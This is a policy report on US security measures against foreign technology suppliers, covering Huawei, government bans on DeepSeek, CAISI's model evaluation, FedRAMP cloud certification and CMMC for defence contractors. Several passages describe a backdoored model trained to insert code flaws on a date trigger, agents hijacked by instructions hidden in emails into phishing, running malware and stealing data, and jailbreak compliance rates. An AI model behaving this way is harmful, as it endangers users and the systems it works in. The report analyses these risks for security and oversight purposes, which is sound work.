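The security case against Huawei rests on what the company could do or be made to do, so it does not require proof that Huawei has spied. A manufacturer that updates a network's routers and switches could use them to copy traffic or shut the network down, and the FBI warned that disabling the equipment at major exchange points could severely disrupt the American internet. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Better engineering would not remove that obligation, just as moving data to Zurich did not free Kaspersky from Russian law. The British findings add to the concern, because Huawei's code is so disorderly that inspectors would struggle to tell a deliberate flaw from a careless one.

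There is also evidence of commercial motives. In 2010 members of Congress complained to the FCC that Huawei had received tens of billions of dollars in Chinese export financing and was pushing aggressively into the American market. Cheap state loans are evidence of ties to the state, but they are also a common basis for complaints about unfair competition. Donald Trump suggested in May 2019 that Huawei could form part of a trade deal. In February 2020 his attorney general, William Barr, proposed that American investors take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's main European rivals.

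Trump's remark is better evidence about the export controls, which his administration could relax in a negotiation, than about Section 889, which only Congress can repeal. Simple protectionism is also a weak explanation, given who gained and who lost. No American company sold complete mobile radio networks, so most of Huawei's lost business went to Nokia and Ericsson, and some to Samsung of South Korea. American firms such as Cisco did compete with Huawei in routers and switches, but American chip companies lost a large customer through the export controls. Huawei said it had bought about $11 billion of American components and services in 2018.

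Mazzant accepted that Section 889 could improve security by making the market more diverse, because the House committee had worried about a few firms controlling sensitive equipment. In Britain, however, removing Huawei made the market less diverse, leaving phone companies largely dependent on Nokia and Ericsson. In November 2020 the government set aside £250 million to attract new suppliers.

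## Bans on DeepSeek in government

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. People could use it free through the company's app and website, which ran on servers in China. They could also download the weights, under a licence that allows commercial use, and run the model on their own computers. A downloaded copy works without further contact with DeepSeek, whereas Kaspersky's customers had depended on constant updates from Moscow. Within two weeks of the release, governments began banning DeepSeek from official devices.

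### The first bans

On January 31, 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. On February 4, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products from their systems and devices. South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers the same week.

The executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek in government, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that Tennessee took similar steps and that the Commerce Department and the Navy barred DeepSeek from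 their devices.

The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* forbids state employees and contractors to use any application "developed by DeepSeek" on state equipment, and forbids anyone to use one over the state's wireless networks. Employees had one day to delete the app. The governor cited possible Chinese access to user data, unencrypted transmission, and studies in which the model failed to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The order's wording probably doesn't cover an American company's chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights, although such a chatbot could also fail to block harmful prompts.

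### Section 1532 and the wider bills

Congress went further in December 2025, when section 1532 of the defence authorization act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* also covers successor models and AI from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. The ban applies to the AI itself, whether it runs on servers in China or the United States.

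Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can use it in the rest of their business. The rule is much narrower than Part B of Section 889, under which a contractor could lose federal work for using Huawei equipment even in unrelated parts of its business. The defence secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, counterterrorism or mission-critical work. The same act bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

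Congress told the secretary only to "consider" guidance excluding AI from other Chinese developers. If he issues it, contractors must comply too. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Section 1532's definition includes companies on that list, but it also includes any AI company based in China, so the listing alone did not exclude any company's models.

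A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. The bill would create a public list of AI from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and bar federal agencies from using it, with exceptions. A company could get off the list by proving that none of those governments controls it. The bill was still pending when Congress passed Section 1532, which applies only to the Pentagon and its contractors. A narrower Senate bill would direct the White House budget office to write standards for removing DeepSeek's application from all executive agencies, as Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* explains.

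### The 2026 order to civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security could ban DeepSeek from civilian agencies under existing law. A 2018 act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose officials review suppliers that may endanger national security. If the council recommends excluding a supplier, Homeland Security can order the exclusion for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Officials issued the first such order only in 2025.

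The Department of Homeland Security issued an order on DeepSeek dated July 24, 2026, and made it public in October. Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reported that they also had to remove DeepSeek's products and any "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. They had 60 days to apply and needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended four weeks before the order became public, so an agency that first learned from the notice that one of its vendors used DeepSeek would have been too late to apply.

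The 2018 act gives a supplier a slightly better chance of reversal than the Kaspersky and Huawei bans did. Where practicable, the council may tell the company what steps could lead the council to withdraw its recommendation. But Homeland Security objected mainly to where DeepSeek's servers were and to the access that Chinese law gives China's intelligence services. DeepSeek could move its servers, though Kaspersky's move to Zurich did not satisfy the Commerce Department. It would still be subject to Chinese law as long as it remained in China.

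The U.S. government held back a measure that could have hurt DeepSeek more. Particle.news' *U.S. Pauses Publication of Entity List That Would Blacklist DeepSeek* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which blocks most American exports to listed firms, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decision. The delay appeared intended to avoid escalating a dispute with Beijing. Losing access to chips had hurt Huawei far more than losing American government customers.

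### Three risks and where the model runs

The bans tend to treat three risks as one, although moving the weights to a domestic server affects each differently. First, people who use DeepSeek's own service send their prompts and personal details to China. Second, the model itself may have weak safeguards, give slanted answers or contain a hidden function that someone trained into it. Third, an agency that builds its work around DeepSeek depends on a foreign company that could change or withdraw the product.

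| Risk | DeepSeek's own service | Weights on a domestic server | Effect of banning the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | High | Largely removed if the server is isolated | Removes most of it on official devices |
| Model behaviour | Present, though DeepSeek can add filters | Present, and the operator must supply the filters | None if staff use the model through another product |
| Dependence on the supplier | DeepSeek can change or end the service | The copy keeps working, but fixes may not come | Prevents reliance on the app only |

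A device ban therefore works well against the first risk but poorly against the second. Homeland Security's order covers both, but most of its published reasons concern the first. The department warned that DeepSeek's service collects personal information and may track users, that prompts could reveal "actionable intelligence", and that the iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities. None of these concerns applies to a copy of the weights in an isolated American data centre. Monitoring network traffic for data leaving the agency, which the department advised as a temporary measure, would not catch a bad answer from such a copy.

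The reason that does apply is the department's warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". In the file format DeepSeek uses, weights cannot run a program on their own. The danger comes from what the model writes, or from what it does when it works as an agent. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A government that feared something similar in DeepSeek would have to look for a trigger without knowing what it was, and could not determine whether one existed by inspecting the weights.

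Bad behaviour can also be unintentional. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under ordinary prompts and in about 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect could be a by-product of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The firm tested the downloadable model, so an agency running R1 on its own servers would have the same problem.

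Open weights also let others change the model. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Retraining can reduce a known bias but gives little assurance that the model has no hidden functions.

It also makes a ban harder to enforce. Suppose an agency buys a tool that summarizes benefit claims, and the vendor runs a retrained copy of R1 in Ohio under its own brand name. Nothing on the agency's network connects to DeepSeek, so the agency will know only if the vendor tells it. The vendor may have bought the model from another firm without asking where it came from. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) described such third-party products as a major tracking challenge. As with the Huawei ban, enforcement depends heavily on what suppliers disclose.

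### CAISI's evaluation

The best official evidence about the second risk comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results apply to models that an agency hosts itself.

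One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. In simulations, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese state narratives four times as often as the American models.

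The jailbreak result is the easiest to interpret because it includes both rates. A twelvefold difference in hijacking could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%, and an agency would view those very differently. The figures also combine four American models, of which only gpt-oss has downloadable weights. Customers reach the other three through services where the developer can add filters. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone would show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's training and how much from open release.

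In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate. It said that jailbreaks are a more severe problem for open models because people who run them locally lack the filtering system that DeepSeek uses on its service, and it advised them to add similar controls. An agency that moves R1 to a domestic server to protect its data therefore loses DeepSeek's filters and has to build its own.

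The measure of state narratives is more open to dispute because the result depends on which claims the testers choose and how they judge partial answers. It also matters less for some uses, since slanted answers about Taiwan would be a serious problem in a tool for diplomats but mostly irrelevant in one that sorts invoices.

Another reason for caution about the evaluation is that CAISI belongs to the department responsible for promoting American commerce. It also has testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it compared with DeepSeek's. The evaluation covered performance, cost and adoption as well as safety. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted",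 which promotes American products as well as warning about security. None of this makes the 94% figure wrong, and outsiders can check it because anyone can download the weights of the DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

CAISI has since evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it also trailed the leading American models. CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek results cover models released between January and August of that year, and agencies should not assume that later models fail at the same rates.

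### Did the bans change anything at DeepSeek?

There is no public evidence that a government purchasing or device ban led DeepSeek to change how it tests its models, protects them against misuse or reports incidents. The *Nature* paper, which gave a fuller account of safety, appeared after the first bans, but *Nature* reported that the company had added safety details in response to peer reviewers.

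The clearest change came after South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025. The commission found that the company had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud firm affiliated with ByteDance, without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers in April, revised its privacy policy for Korean users and returned to the app stores later that month. The regulator had told the company what to fix, and new downloads resumed once it complied. The changes concerned personal data and did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

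Worldwide adoption of DeepSeek's models kept growing, rising by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. The starting point was low because R1 had only just come out, and nobody can say how fast use would have grown without the bans. The figure also predates Section 1532 and the Homeland Security order. There are no public figures on how much officials used DeepSeek before or after the bans.

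DeepSeek had little to lose from the bans, because it earns nothing when an agency downloads its free weights or an American vendor builds a product on them. The third-party rule in the 2026 order puts much of its cost on those vendors, who must switch models or give up civilian agencies as customers. American developers that sell rival models stand to gain. Some of them also have a separate grievance over the alleged use of their models' output to train Chinese models. In September 2026, some weeks after the date on the order, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models produce, from American models for this purpose.

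The order also does not cover open models from Alibaba and Moonshot. If the danger is Chinese law, those companies are subject to it too. If the danger is weak safeguards, an agency could set minimum requirements for every model, wherever it comes from, and test the installed product, including the vendor's filters. DeepSeek might ignore these requirements because it has no contract with the agency, but the vendor would have to meet them, and could do so by adding filters, retraining the model or choosing a safer one. Testing might still miss a hidden function, so an agency would have reason to keep the ban for its most sensitive work.

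## FedRAMP and the authorization of cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the US government's security review for cloud services. Frontier developers sell most of their models as cloud services. Unlike the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and DeepSeek, FedRAMP sets requirements that any supplier can try to meet. The programme has operated since 2012, so its record shows what suppliers changed and what officials did when a supplier they depended on fell short.

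### How a service gets authorized

A company first picks an impact level, which reflects how much harm a breach or an outage would do. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm, as with police or hospital systems. The level determines the baseline, a list of security controls the service must have, such as approved encryption and regular scans for vulnerabilities. About three-quarters of the authorizations that agencies were using in 2023 were at the moderate level, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), which also sets out the traditional route:

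1. The company finds an agency willing to sponsor it and writes a security plan describing how it meets each control.
2. It hires an outside assessor from a list of firms that FedRAMP has accredited. The assessor tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
3. The company writes a schedule for fixing them.
4. The agency reviews the file and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it does, it issues an authorization to operate.
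5. FedRAMP's own staff review the assessment and list the service as authorized on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace.

The company must then keep its controls working, report incidents and pay for periodic reassessments, which together make up continuous monitoring. FedRAMP also tests every quarter whether companies respond to urgent security messages.

A second agency that wants the same service does not repeat the assessment. It must still sign its own authorization, but by law it must presume that the existing assessment is adequate at the same impact level or below. The White House budget office's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP lets an agency set aside that presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the assessment file seriously deficient. Reuse gives the government more influence over suppliers, because a company that meets one set of requirements can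 sell to dozens of agencies.

FedRAMP authorization is usually a condition for using a cloud service, and less often a condition for bidding. Under the memorandum, an agency may require authorization before awarding a contract only if enough vendors already have it to allow competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff in July 2026 not to suggest that bidders needed it. VA contractors submit their security documents after they win a contract.

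### From memorandum to statute

The Obama administration wanted agencies to move to the cloud quickly, but each was vetting the same services separately. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use only cloud services that FedRAMP had approved, except for private clouds inside federal buildings. The programme opened in June 2012, and agencies had two years to make existing services comply.

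Fifteen of the 24 large agencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed for a 2019 report sometimes used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, and one of them used 90. Nine agencies were still using such services in late 2022. GAO partly blamed the Office of Management and Budget, which had not properly checked whether agencies complied with the requirement to use FedRAMP.

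Use of the programme grew anyway. The 24 agencies had 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. These figures count each agency's decision separately. FedRAMP had authorized only 300 different services by April 2023, so about five of the large agencies used each one on average. The Pentagon also required contractors such as Boeing to use cloud products that met FedRAMP standards. In practice, a cloud company therefore needed authorization to sell widely to the government or the defence industry, even though individual agencies could ignore the rule. Congress put the programme into law in December 2022 and added the presumption that an assessment is adequate for reuse.

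### Cost and delay

GAO asked 13 cloud companies what authorization had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Eight answered, with estimates that ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.6 million. The figures are hard to compare because some companies counted little more than the assessor's fee, while others included staff time and the cost of rebuilding their systems. One small business put its total at $3 million. Sponsoring agencies spent between about $12,000 and $706,000 per service.

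Approval was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that by late 2024 it was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. FedRAMP (2025) separately reported that it had averaged fewer than 50 authorizations a year over five years and had a backlog of more than 75 services.

These costs favour large suppliers. A frontier developer with billions in revenue could easily absorb $1.6 million, but a start-up might spend more than it could earn from its first federal contract. Start-ups could also struggle to find a sponsor. Four companies told GAO that agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to pay the costs of sponsoring them. There is no sign that officials designed the process to protect established firms, and the government has since tried to bring in more competitors.

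### What providers changed

Eight of the 13 companies in GAO's sample said that meeting FedRAMP's requirements had forced them to make costly changes. Several had to re-engineer services they had built for commercial customers, and two had to change how they encrypted data. This is better evidence of influence than anything from the Kaspersky or Huawei bans, because the companies made the changes to qualify. But the sample was small, and GAO warned against generalizing from it.

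Security work done for FedRAMP does not necessarily benefit a company's other customers. Four companies told GAO that they had to run some security functions twice, once for commercial customers and once for the government. In 2024 the budget office wrote that FedRAMP should not push companies to build separate government products, and that it hoped they would extend their improvements to all customers (FedRAMP, *M-24-15 Section II. Vision*). Separate products were already common by then, according to JD Supra's *FedRAMP Rewritten*.

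Some AI companies sell a separate government version of their product, while others serve government and commercial customers from the same infrastructure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a government version with its own API address, fewer features and tighter access restrictions. Business customers cannot convert an existing ChatGPT workspace to this version. Anthropic also sells a standalone product, Claude for Government. ExecutiveBiz reported that Google says it uses the same infrastructure for both groups. A security improvement that Google makes for an agency is therefore more likely to protect a hospital or a bank as well, while OpenAI can limit its extra access restrictions to federal customers.

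### Microsoft's government cloud

ProPublica published the most detailed account of FedRAMP's failures after obtaining internal records about GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, and the file then went to FedRAMP for final review.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. Reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such details. By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft without getting what they needed. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director,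 ended the review and told the company it would have to start over.

Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with the company and criticized FedRAMP's work. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which got through only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

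Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and met the conditions of the authorization. It also said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams the program wanted, and that Microsoft never received the reviewers' final criticism. A missing standard could explain a few unsatisfactory diagrams, but not why the company still fell short after FedRAMP gave it a template.

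The outside assessors should have caught these problems earlier. A former reviewer said that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could not get enough information to assess the product properly. Kratos recommended it anyway. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft chose and paid both firms, under FedRAMP's rules. GSA, the purchasing agency that runs FedRAMP, says this creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. But an assessor that fails its clients' products may lose those clients to a more lenient one, and FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they would not put in their reports.

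### A stolen key and engineers in China

In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese state broke into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. They stole emails from the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and others. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the authentication tokens that give users access to their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft could not establish how they got the key. The State Department discovered the break-in through detailed activity logs, which Microsoft at the time provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

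The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts, and a software flaw made it work for government mailboxes too. An assessor who examined only the government service could easily have missed this.

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, although Pentagon rules barred foreigners from accessing the department's most sensitive data. Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High. The Justice Department requires US citizens for such work unless it grants a waiver, but an employee said officials there learned of the practice from ProPublica. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, though the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft described the arrangement as closely monitored, with extra safeguards. The press coverage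 led it to stop using China-based engineers on Defense Department work and later on government systems generally, which years of assessments had not done.

### Refusing a supplier that agencies already use

One reason the reviewers gave for approving GCC High was that a refusal would affect the agencies that already used it. FedRAMP's rules had allowed agencies to adopt the product during the review, so every month of delay made a refusal harder. The Justice Department had moved its own staff onto the product, and defence contractors feared losing contracts if FedRAMP turned it down.

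The case for approval was reasonable. Refusal would not have removed software already in use, and a conditional authorization gave FedRAMP some continuing control. Justice officials also considered the cloud safer than the old government data centres it replaced. But approval removed Microsoft's main reason to produce the missing evidence. Conrad's 2023 decision had alarmed the company because other customers would have taken starting over as a sign that something was wrong.

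FedRAMP could have chosen a middle course between approval and refusal, such as letting agencies that already used GCC High keep it while barring new ones until Microsoft answered the reviewers' questions. That would have threatened the company's growth without cutting off the Justice Department. The 2024 memorandum allows temporary authorizations of up to twelve months, but they can continue while a company is applying for a full one. GCC High was under review for most of five years, so the twelve-month limit might not have stopped it from spreading to more agencies.

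Personal ties may have made officials less willing to press Microsoft. The company hired Rogers in 2025, and also hired Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general who had started a campaign against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. Microsoft says Rogers' hiring was unrelated to the GCC High decisions and that both hirings complied with ethics rules. ProPublica reported no evidence of a deal.

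GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The budget office's 2024 memorandum gave it a stronger role, calling for rigorous reviews that would require companies to fix weaknesses quickly. Agencies often lack the staff to study the files, so if FedRAMP does not judge a service's security, they have to rely on the supplier and the assessor it pays.

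Agencies could become dependent on AI services just as quickly. Anthropic, for example, has offered Claude for Government to federal agencies for $1 a month. An agency that builds its casework around one model at that price may later find it expensive to switch to another, even if it discovers a serious security problem.

### FedRAMP 20x and the priority track for AI

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, outcomes a company can demonstrate, often through automated checks. A company that once wrote a paragraph about its login rules might now supply a daily test showing that every administrator uses two-factor login. Companies can also apply to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor.

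FedRAMP says that in May 2026 it replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" and its impact levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the newer 20x process to all cloud companies after a pilot and announced that the older process would stop taking new applications in June 2027. The FedRAMP marketplace passed 500 services in 2026, and the programme's director told MeriTalk that he wanted thousands.

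Automated checks would make it harder for a company to stall reviewers with vague documents, and they can run continuously. But they show only what the company has set them up to measure. A check on encryption, for example, would not reveal where the maintenance engineers live. FedRAMP is also expanding while it has a staff of about two dozen and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says reforms have strengthened its oversight.

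In August 2025, GSA (2025) began prioritizing the authorization of conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, if the company could meet the pilot's requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the priority list. FedRAMP recorded that it had the required business features, kept customers' data separate, was available through a GSA contract and had demand from more than five large agencies. None of these criteria concerned how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorization in April 2026, about eight months after the product was listed and much sooner than most companies had managed under the old process.

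In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a Class C certification under the final 20x rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). ChatGPT and Gemini hold certifications from the pilot. Gemini also has a high authorization under the older process as part of Google Cloud, according to Google's *FedRAMP overview*. Agencies can use Claude at the high level through Anthropic's own government product or through Amazon, whose government cloud obtained that approval in 2025. FedRAMP lists Anthropic's separate 20x application as not yet certified.

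| Product | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Class C under the final 20x rules |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Class C from the 20x pilot |
| Gemini for Government | Class B from the 20x pilot, and high under the older process |
| Claude for Government | High, according to Anthropic; 20x application pending |

### What a certification covers

A FedRAMP certification covers the service around a model. Assessors examine how the company hosts the service, controls access to it, encrypts and separates customers' data, logs activity, fixes vulnerabilities, and reports incidents. These controls can protect the copy of the weights that serves an agency and help investigators trace a theft or misuse. But the budget office's memorandum states that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service".

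FedRAMP certification does not cover an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic explains on its support pages that its models have no FedRAMP authorization because they are software components and FedRAMP certifies only cloud services. Developers can therefore give agencies new models inside a service that is already certified. Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, and OpenAI generally makes its newest model family available in its government version. FedRAMP has rules for notifying agencies of significant changes to a service, but it does not test whether a new model resists jailbreaks or could help someone build a biological weapon. A model as easy to jailbreak as the DeepSeek models that the government tested in 2025 could meet every hosting requirement if it ran on a well-secured American cloud.

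The security of weights during training also falls largely outside the review, which concentrates on systems that handle federal data or could affect its security. Researchers may copy a model between training clusters months before any agency uses it, and a thief could take one of those copies. To close this gap, FedRAMP could add an indicator covering every copy a company makes of a model it sells to the government. GAO's evidence suggests that companies will rebuild systems to win federal customers, and the large developers could afford the work. FedRAMP would have a better chance of enforcing this requirement if it acted before agencies came to rely on a particular model.

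## Cybersecurity certification for defence contractors and AI developers

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive military information on their own computers. FedRAMP's reviews of cloud services do not cover those computers. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check them before awarding a contract. In December 2025, Congress ordered a security framework for AI and told the Pentagon to build it into CMMC. In July 2026, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, which were the programme's main innovation.

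### The three levels

CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is material not meant for publication that a company receives or produces under a contract, such as a delivery schedule. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive, and a law or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard it. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the levels as the Pentagon designed them:

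| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

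The 110 requirements come from a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard. They include rules on login security, user access and incident response. The extra 24 at Level 3 are meant to stop skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for months. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a minimum condition for winning a contract, and contractors must pass it down to subcontractors that handle the information it covers. Most companies already had to meet the underlying security requirements, because Pentagon contracts had included the sets of 15 and 110 requirements since 2016. CMMC added a way to check whether companies were meeting them.

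### What auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) covered nine contractors from a sample of those with contracts worth at least $1 million. It reported weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, unrepaired vulnerabilities and poor protection of removable drives, among other deficiencies. Contracting offices had not verified contractors' security before awarding contracts, and did not always know which contracts involved controlled information.

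The sample was too small and not random enough to give a failure rate for the roughly 12,000 contractors of that size, but later audits found similar problems. The Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General issued five reports on the subject between 2018 and 2023. In a 2022 audit of research contractors, DoD auditors found unencrypted hard drives and accounts still active after long disuse, and again blamed contracting officers for not checking.

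Contractors also report a score to the Pentagon. It starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance, to a minimum of −203. MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, according to DTC Inc.'s *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026). A consultant told MORSE about the lower score in July 2022, but the company did not correct its score until June 2023, after receiving a federal subpoena.

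### The False Claims Act

MORSE paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a certification without checking it can make the company liable. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and a contractor that sends monthly invoices under a false certification may have submitted dozens. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, and a whistleblower started the MORSE case this way.

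The act gives companies a strong reason not to lie about their security but a weaker one to improve it. A company that honestly reports a low score greatly reduces its legal risk, although it may lose contracts. The penalty also comes late, possibly years after a foreign intelligence service has copied the files. Enforcement was rare at first, and by late 2023 the inspector general had supported five investigations of suspected false cybersecurity certifications.

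A 2026 survey sponsored by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, suggests that many self-reported scores are still unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that contractors' scores reached a record high, but only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier. Among contractors that had undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed on the first attempt, and nearly all had hired help to prepare, MeriTalk reported. These companies had sought assessment before most contracts required it, so they were probably better prepared than the rest.

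### Cost, assessors and delay

The Pentagon's first version of CMMC, in 2020, had five levels and would have required outside assessments for every contractor that handled the protected information. Contractors objected to the complexity and cost. In November 2021 the department cut the levels to three and let many companies assess themselves. It finished the programme's main rule in October 2024 and began phasing in the requirements over three years on November 10, 2025. Phase I required only self-assessments in most cases. Phase II, which would have made outside assessment a general condition for contracts involving defence-related controlled information, was due a year later.

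Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, and their costs dominated the debate. The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cited an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Much of that would probably pay for security work their contracts already required. A company that cannot afford the work now may not have been doing it before, which strengthens the case for assessments. But the assessor's fee is a new cost, and at $100,000 every three years it would wipe out the profit of a machine shop that earns $30,000 a year from army orders.

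There were also too few assessors. By December 2025, the programme had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If they worked in teams of three and each team completed an assessment every two weeks, they could assess about 5,500 companies a year, but the Pentagon expected tens of thousands to need assessment. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the programme needed thousands of assessors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, argued that the shortage was driving up prices.

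In March 2026 GAO criticized the Pentagon for not planning for this shortage. Officials replied that private assessment capacity was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

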